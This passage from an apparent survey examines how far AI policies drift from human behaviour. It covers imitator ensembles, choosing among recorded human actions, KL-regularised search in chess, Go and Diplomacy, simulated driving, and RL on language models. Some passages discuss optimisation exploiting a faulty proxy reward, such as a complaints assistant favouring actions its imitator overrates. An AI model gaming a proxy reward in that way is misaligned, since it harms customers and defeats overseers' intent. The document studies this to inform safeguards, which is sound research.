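An approximation that takes less computation is to train several imitators on the same demonstrations, with different random starting points or different samples of the data. Designers can then use the lowest probability any imitator assigns to each action, or ask a person when the imitators disagree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda cite a 2019 experiment by Menda and colleagues in which deferring to the demonstrator when there was disagreement made an imitator more robust.

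An ensemble reduces the part of E_π[ln(b/h)] that varies from one training run to another. It does not help where every member overestimates the same action, and a small ensemble will miss most of the unlikely hypotheses that pessimism depends on. Even if each member were an independent draw from the posterior, five members would have a 95% chance of missing a hypothesis with 1% of the posterior weight. Reducing that chance to 1% would take 459 members. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on ensembles where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the members cover every relevant possibility.

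An ensemble's disagreement can fail as a training signal. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) trains a robot policy with a reward that turns negative when disagreement exceeds a threshold set from expert data. For one type of policy, disagreement often stayed below the threshold, so the reward was almost always positive and provided little guidance.

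Wagenmaker and colleagues use an ensemble for the opposite purpose, to make the base policy broader. They train its members on slightly altered demonstrations, measure how much their predictions vary, and add that much noise to the demonstrated actions. A pessimistic designer would use the same measurement to narrow the policy. The system would then be unable to act alone wherever the members disagree, including in many new situations where fine-tuning might have found better actions than people take. It would also need several times as much computation.

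### Choosing only among recorded human actions

Designers can also do without an imitator if they have n independent records of what people did in a given situation. The system can then repeat the recorded action with the highest proxy reward. This is best-of-n sampling from the human distribution h itself, so averaged over the possible sets of records, no action becomes more than n times as likely as it is among people. Choosing at random from the best fraction q of the records lowers that cap to 1/q. Repeating a recorded action also avoids the problem that Carey's networks had, which was failing to reproduce the high-scoring games they had learned from.

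Limiting a system to recorded human actions prevents it from giving too much probability to actions people never take, but sampling error remains. If one of 1,000 records contains a one-in-a-million action, that action's share of the records is 1,000 times too high, and a system that reuses the records may choose it every time. The guarantee still holds on average across possible sets of records, because a set of 1,000 has only about a 0.1% chance of containing the action. But if a set does contain it, the harm can occur in every case that uses that set.

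However, such a system cannot respond to anything new. It can choose between refunding and investigating, but it cannot write a reply that mentions the details of this customer's complaint. Long exchanges also soon run out of matching records. If customers can respond in ten equally likely ways at each turn, 1,000 recorded conversations leave about one match after three turns. Designers could use records from similar situations instead, but people may have done things in those situations that they would never do in the current one, so b would again differ from h.

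## Measured drift in game-playing agents and language models

Board games offer the most direct test of drift from human behaviour, because websites store millions of human games and researchers can keep some out of training, then check how well a policy predicts the moves people made in them. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of positions in which the policy's most probable move is the one the person chose. Cross-entropy, the average of −ln π(a) over the human moves, is more informative. It is also the loss used to train an imitator, and if one policy's cross-entropy is 0.02 nats lower than another's, its KL(h‖π) is also 0.02 nats lower. Researchers studying language models more often measure the distance from the base model, or compare model text with human text one feature at a time.

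### Chess and Go

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested whether a program can play better than an imitator without becoming less like people. Their chess imitators were the Maia models, each trained on about 10 million online games to predict the moves of players with a particular rating. For Go, they trained a network on 73,000 professional games. Before each move, the program explored about 50 possible continuations, favouring moves to which the imitator gave high probability. This kind of search approximately maximises the expected result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) minus β KL(b‖π).

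The table gives results for the chess model of players rated 1900 to 1999 and for the Go model. The β values are converted from the search's own setting. The last column for each game is the program's score against the imitator over 1,000 games, with draws counting as half a win.

| β | Chess: accuracy | Chess: cross-entropy | Chess: score | Go: accuracy | Go: cross-entropy | Go: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
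| Imitator alone | 53.2% | 1.440 | – | 57.8% | 1.388 | – |
| 1.4 | 53.6% | 1.429 | 72% | 58.1% | 1.362 | 73% |
| 0.7 | 54.0% | 1.422 | 80% | 58.3% | 1.359 | 81% |
| 0.3 | 54.3% | 1.418 | 88% | 58.5% | 1.362 | 88% |
| 0.14 | 53.8% | 1.443 | 92% | 58.1% | 1.391 | 95% |
| 0.07 | 52.4% | 1.529 | 94% | 57.1% | 1.478 | 96% |

In both games, moderate search moved the policy away from the imitator and closer to human play. At β = 0.3, the chess program's KL(h‖π) was 0.022 nats per move lower than the imitator's. At β = 0.14, its cross-entropy matched the imitator's within the margin of error, although the program scored 92% against the imitator. Only the weakest penalty made the program clearly less human-like. Go programs that learned without human games predicted professional moves much less accurately, at 35% to 43%.

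This is probably because strong players calculate ahead, while the imitator picks a move in a single pass through a network. For players rated 1900 to 1999, search added 0.8 percentage points of accuracy in three-minute games and about 2 points in the slowest games, where people have time to plan. For players rated 1100 to 1199, it never added more than 0.2 points.

Search also helped because the reward matched what the players wanted. An imitator gives some losing moves too much probability. People avoid those moves because they lose, and search rejects them for the same reason. The complaints assistant's proxy reward instead favours the action that the imitator overestimates. The chess and Go results therefore show that optimisation can correct an imitator's errors when the reward is nearly right, but they are much weaker evidence about faulty rewards.

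*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) shows more directly that an imitator's errors depend on how good the moves are. Carlson took the 16 moves that a newer imitator, Maia-3, ranked highest, added a chess engine's evaluation of each, and trained a small network to adjust their probabilities. He trained it only to predict human moves, with no reward for winning. Its cross-entropy on held-out moves was less than 1% below Maia-3's for players rated 2500 to 2800, but 22% below for players rated above 3000. The second figure comes from only 105 players, though the network predicted 91% of them better than Maia-3 did.

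Carlson also found that records of "human" play can contain a lot of machine play. Before filtering, 76% to 98% of the moves in the samples above 3000 came from accounts that the website labels as bots or has flagged for breaking its rules. An imitator trained on those samples would mostly have copied chess engines, so no bound on drift from that imitator would have kept a program close to human play.

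Playing strength is another way to compare a program with people. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, which learned from human games and searches for longer in positions where people would think for longer. Against online opponents rated from 1000 to 2600, the skill gap between Allie and its opponents averaged only 49 rating points. However, players of equal strength can choose very different moves.

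All these measures can miss rare inhuman moves, because putting 1% of the probability on such moves worsens the score by less than half as much as search improved it in chess. The tests also use positions that people reached, but a stronger program may steer games into positions that people rarely see.

### Diplomacy

A chess program can win without following human conventions. In Diplomacy, however, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and usually need allies to succeed, so an agent with unfamiliar habits is at a disadvantage. In the "no-press" version, players cannot send messages and can signal their intentions only through their moves.

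Jacob and colleagues built a no-press agent that chooses from up to 30 actions that are likely under the imitator and maximises expected score minus β KL(π‖b), the same objective as a tilted policy. They tested its predictions on 226 held-out human games and its strength in 700 games against six copies of the imitator. At β = 0.1, it predicted human actions about as accurately as the imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much. At β = 0.001, it beat search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. Search without a penalty predicted human actions poorly even though it chose from the same kind of shortlist, so the shortlist alone was not enough to keep an agent human-like.

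The theoretical bound cannot explain this success. Jacob and colleagues prove that, after enough planning, the agent's KL divergence from the imitator is at most D/β, where D is the highest possible reward. This is essentially the same as the earlier limit of R/β for a tilted policy. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the limit is 10 nats per turn at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001 it is 1,000 nats, which would allow almost any move.

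In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues used the penalty in training as well as planning. Their agent, Diplodocus, learned by playing against copies of itself, with β varying between copies to represent players who follow human habits more or less closely. They entered two versions of Diplodocus and two other agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that one player was an agent but not which one.

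| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play, β of 0.01 or 0.1 | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play, β of 0.0001 or 0.1 | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to the imitator | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

Seven equally skilled players would each average 14.3%. The margins are one standard error, so the top three agents are too close to rank, but DORA was clearly weaker. It had outperformed people in a two-player version of the game, where alliances do not matter.

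The researchers also tracked how well the agents predicted moves in about 630 held-out human games. DORA and DNVI, both trained without a penalty, drifted away from human play as training continued. DNVI had started from the imitator, so a human starting point alone did not prevent drift. Diplodocus-High became much stronger and still predicted people well. But this test used the trained network without search. In the tournament, Diplodocus planned its moves with β = 0.0001 after the first turn, so its play there may have been less human-like.

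#### Cicero and the people who played it

Cicero plays the full version of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate by text message. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how it combines human-anchored planning with a language model trained on the messages from about 40,000 games. For its own moves, Cicero chooses the action with the highest expected reward plus 0.003 times the logarithm of the imitator's probability. If rewards are scores between 0 and 1, Cicero would choose an action a million times less likely than another under the imitator for a gain in expected reward of just over 0.04.

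In 40 anonymous online games of Diplomacy, Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It sent 5,277 messages, and nothing players wrote during the games suggested that they thought it was a machine, although one voiced a suspicion afterwards. Its good behaviour depended partly on filters that removed bad messages, because a language model copies the style of its own earlier messages, so one incoherent message makes others more likely. In a small test, the main filter caught 83% of nonsensical messages.

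If people don't suspect that a machine is playing, their failure to notice it is weak evidence that it plays like a human. In the games that *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) describes, people knew in advance that a computer was playing, and they could reliably, though not perfectly, tell which players were Cicero. Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it controlled three to five of the seven players in each game, so it would have won many of them by chance.

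### Driving with 30 minutes of human data

Agents in simulated driving also have to fit in with people. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) rewarded agents only for reaching a destination without crashing or leaving the road. The agents practised among copies of themselves for the equivalent of about 60 years. Some were also penalised for departing from an imitator trained on as little as 30 minutes of human driving.

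The researchers tested the agents in 10,000 new scenarios where the other vehicles replayed recorded human drives. A realism score measured how closely the agents' driving resembled the recordings.

| Agent | Human data | Collisions at fault | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no penalty | None | 2.1% | 0.680 |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 0.725 |
| Imitation with fine-tuning | 52 days | 1.6% | 0.755 |

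The penalty made the agents safer and more human-like, but they remained further from human driving than the best imitator, which crashed more often. Agents with the penalty took 64 steps on average to finish, compared with 38 without it, because they left larger gaps and gave way at junctions. Serious collisions, with a speed change above 15 miles per hour, fell from about 50 to about one, but the share of journeys in which the vehicle left the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%.

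More human data did not improve realism, and Cornelisse and colleagues suspect that the quality of their simple imitator is the limit. Their penalty was also KL(b‖π), which barely rises when an agent adds new behaviour, so training with it can make an agent give way without reliably preventing rare, strange manoeuvres. The other vehicles in the test could not react to the agent, so the results may not carry over to real roads. In the 200 hardest scenarios, the penalised agents caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time.

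### How far language models move from their base models

Most KL figures for language models, including the 10 to 20 nats in the over-optimisation and silent-teacher experiments, measure distance from the base model, not from human behaviour. Many developers now weaken or drop the KL term when training on tasks with checkable answers. Researchers often judge the effect of such training by which problems the model can solve.

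#### Can training take a model beyond its base?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. They often test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves each problem on 20% of attempts scores 20% on pass@1 and 97% on pass@16. A model that always solves three-quarters of the problems and never solves the rest scores 75% on both.

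If the base model catches up as k grows, training has mainly made the model more reliable on problems that the base model could already solve. If the trained model stays ahead, it may have learned something new, but that conclusion depends on how many attempts the researchers allow. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and training raises this to one in two. With 256 attempts, the base model has only a 2.5% chance of success, so the ability looks new. Yet the change requires only 3.9 nats, well within the KL distances above. Language models normally give every possible answer some probability, so the base model can in principle produce a correct solution, and pass@k tests whether it does so often enough for one to appear within k attempts.

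With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, an exact tilt never lowers the probability of success on any problem, so it can't lower pass@k at any k. If a trained model does worse than its base model when both have many attempts, training must have failed to reach the tilted policy or had a different objective. For example, learning to solve some problems may have made the network worse at others.

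#### Loss of variety

Nicolicioiu and colleagues cite several studies, including work by Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, showing that models' outputs become less random during reinforcement learning. They also cite Kirk and colleagues, who found less variety after RLHF than after fine-tuning on examples alone. Their own experiments compare GRPO with self-distillation, which trains a model to imitate a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer. The table shows average results on four sets of science questions, with three training runs per method.

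| Model | Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B | GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

Self-distillation did at least as well on the first attempt but gained much less from further attempts. This pattern does not hold in every subject. In materials science, for example, the self-distilled Olmo model was better on both measures. The table leaves out the base models, so it does not show whether either method went beyond them.

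A second experiment measured variety more directly, by counting how many categories of words a 1.7-billion-parameter model used in 64 attempts to find a path through a graph. Each valid route passed through a different category, such as birds or fruits. The model trained with self-distillation used the fewest categories, and it failed almost completely on a harder test that required the less obvious routes. Showing it more varied correct answers did not help. GRPO also produced fairly little variety until the researchers added a reward for using different categories. Every method included a KL penalty, so the penalty alone did not preserve variety.

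Nicolicioiu and colleagues also warn against using entropy per token to measure variety. A model can vary its wording a great deal while repeating the same approach. On the science questions, the self-distilled models had higher entropy per token than the GRPO models but lower pass@16 on average.

Even an exact KL-regularised optimum can have little variety. Suppose the base policy solves a problem by one method 30% of the time and by another 0.3%. If both earn the same reward, tilting keeps the ratio at 100 to 1, so the second method accounts for only about 1% of correct answers however weak the penalty is. The rarer method would have to earn 4.6β more to become equally common, where β is the strength of the penalty. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) discusses a similar result in chess and reports earlier work in which variety depended mainly on the strength of the penalty and the size of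 the rewards relative to the base probabilities, and less on the direction of KL. Its own chess experiments therefore choose β by measurement.

### How model text differs from human text

Nobody can calculate how likely a person is to write a particular essay, so researchers compare how often people and models use particular words and constructions. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises a study by Reinhart and colleagues, who gave six language models 500 words of human writing and asked for the next 500. The researchers measured 66 features of grammar and style. Instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses (such as "smiling at the crowd") two to five times as often as people, and nominalisations (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives) 1.5 to 2 times as often. A classifier choosing between the six models and a human identified the writer of a text correctly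 66% of the time, compared with 14% by guessing.

GPT-4o and its smaller version used words such as "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did. A change like this is obvious to readers but adds little KL divergence. If people use a word once in a million words and a model uses it once in 10,000, the difference adds only about 0.2 nats over a 500-word answer. A KL limit of 10 nats would allow many such changes.

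*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that people use a larger vocabulary than language models and vary their phrases more. The phrase "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in its large collection of model text and 870 times in the human collection.

A difference from human writing matters only if it is larger than the differences among people. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) therefore compares each model's continuation of a text with the human continuation, and scales the difference by how much two consecutive passages of human text differ. Text that is much more uniform than human writing also counts as a failure, even if its average style matches.

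*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares how people and language models edit essays. When people revised their own essays, the frequency of each part of speech typically changed by less than 5%. When asked for minimal edits, models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. The model-edited essays became more formal and less personal.

Language models keep some of their own style even when asked to copy someone else's. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models wrote reviews in the style of particular people, and each model's reviews still formed a distinct cluster when the researchers plotted them by similarity. The plotting methods distort distances, so the clusters show that the styles differ but not by how much.

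These comparisons are between the finished system and people, so the differences they find combine the imitator's errors with the effects of later training and of the prompt. To find out how much drift comes from optimisation, researchers must also measure the base model's text in the same way. The choice of human text matters too, because a model may match the average of its training data and still differ from the essays or reviews used in a particular test.

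*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) used linguistic features to separate original scientific writing from versions modified by language models. Given one text of each kind, its regression would rank them correctly only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. This implies a total variation distance of at least 0.16. The true distance could be much larger, because the regression uses only the features the researchers chose. Even a classifier that used every feature would reveal little about rare behaviour, because something that a model writes once in 100,000 texts, and a person never would, barely affects the classifier's success rate.
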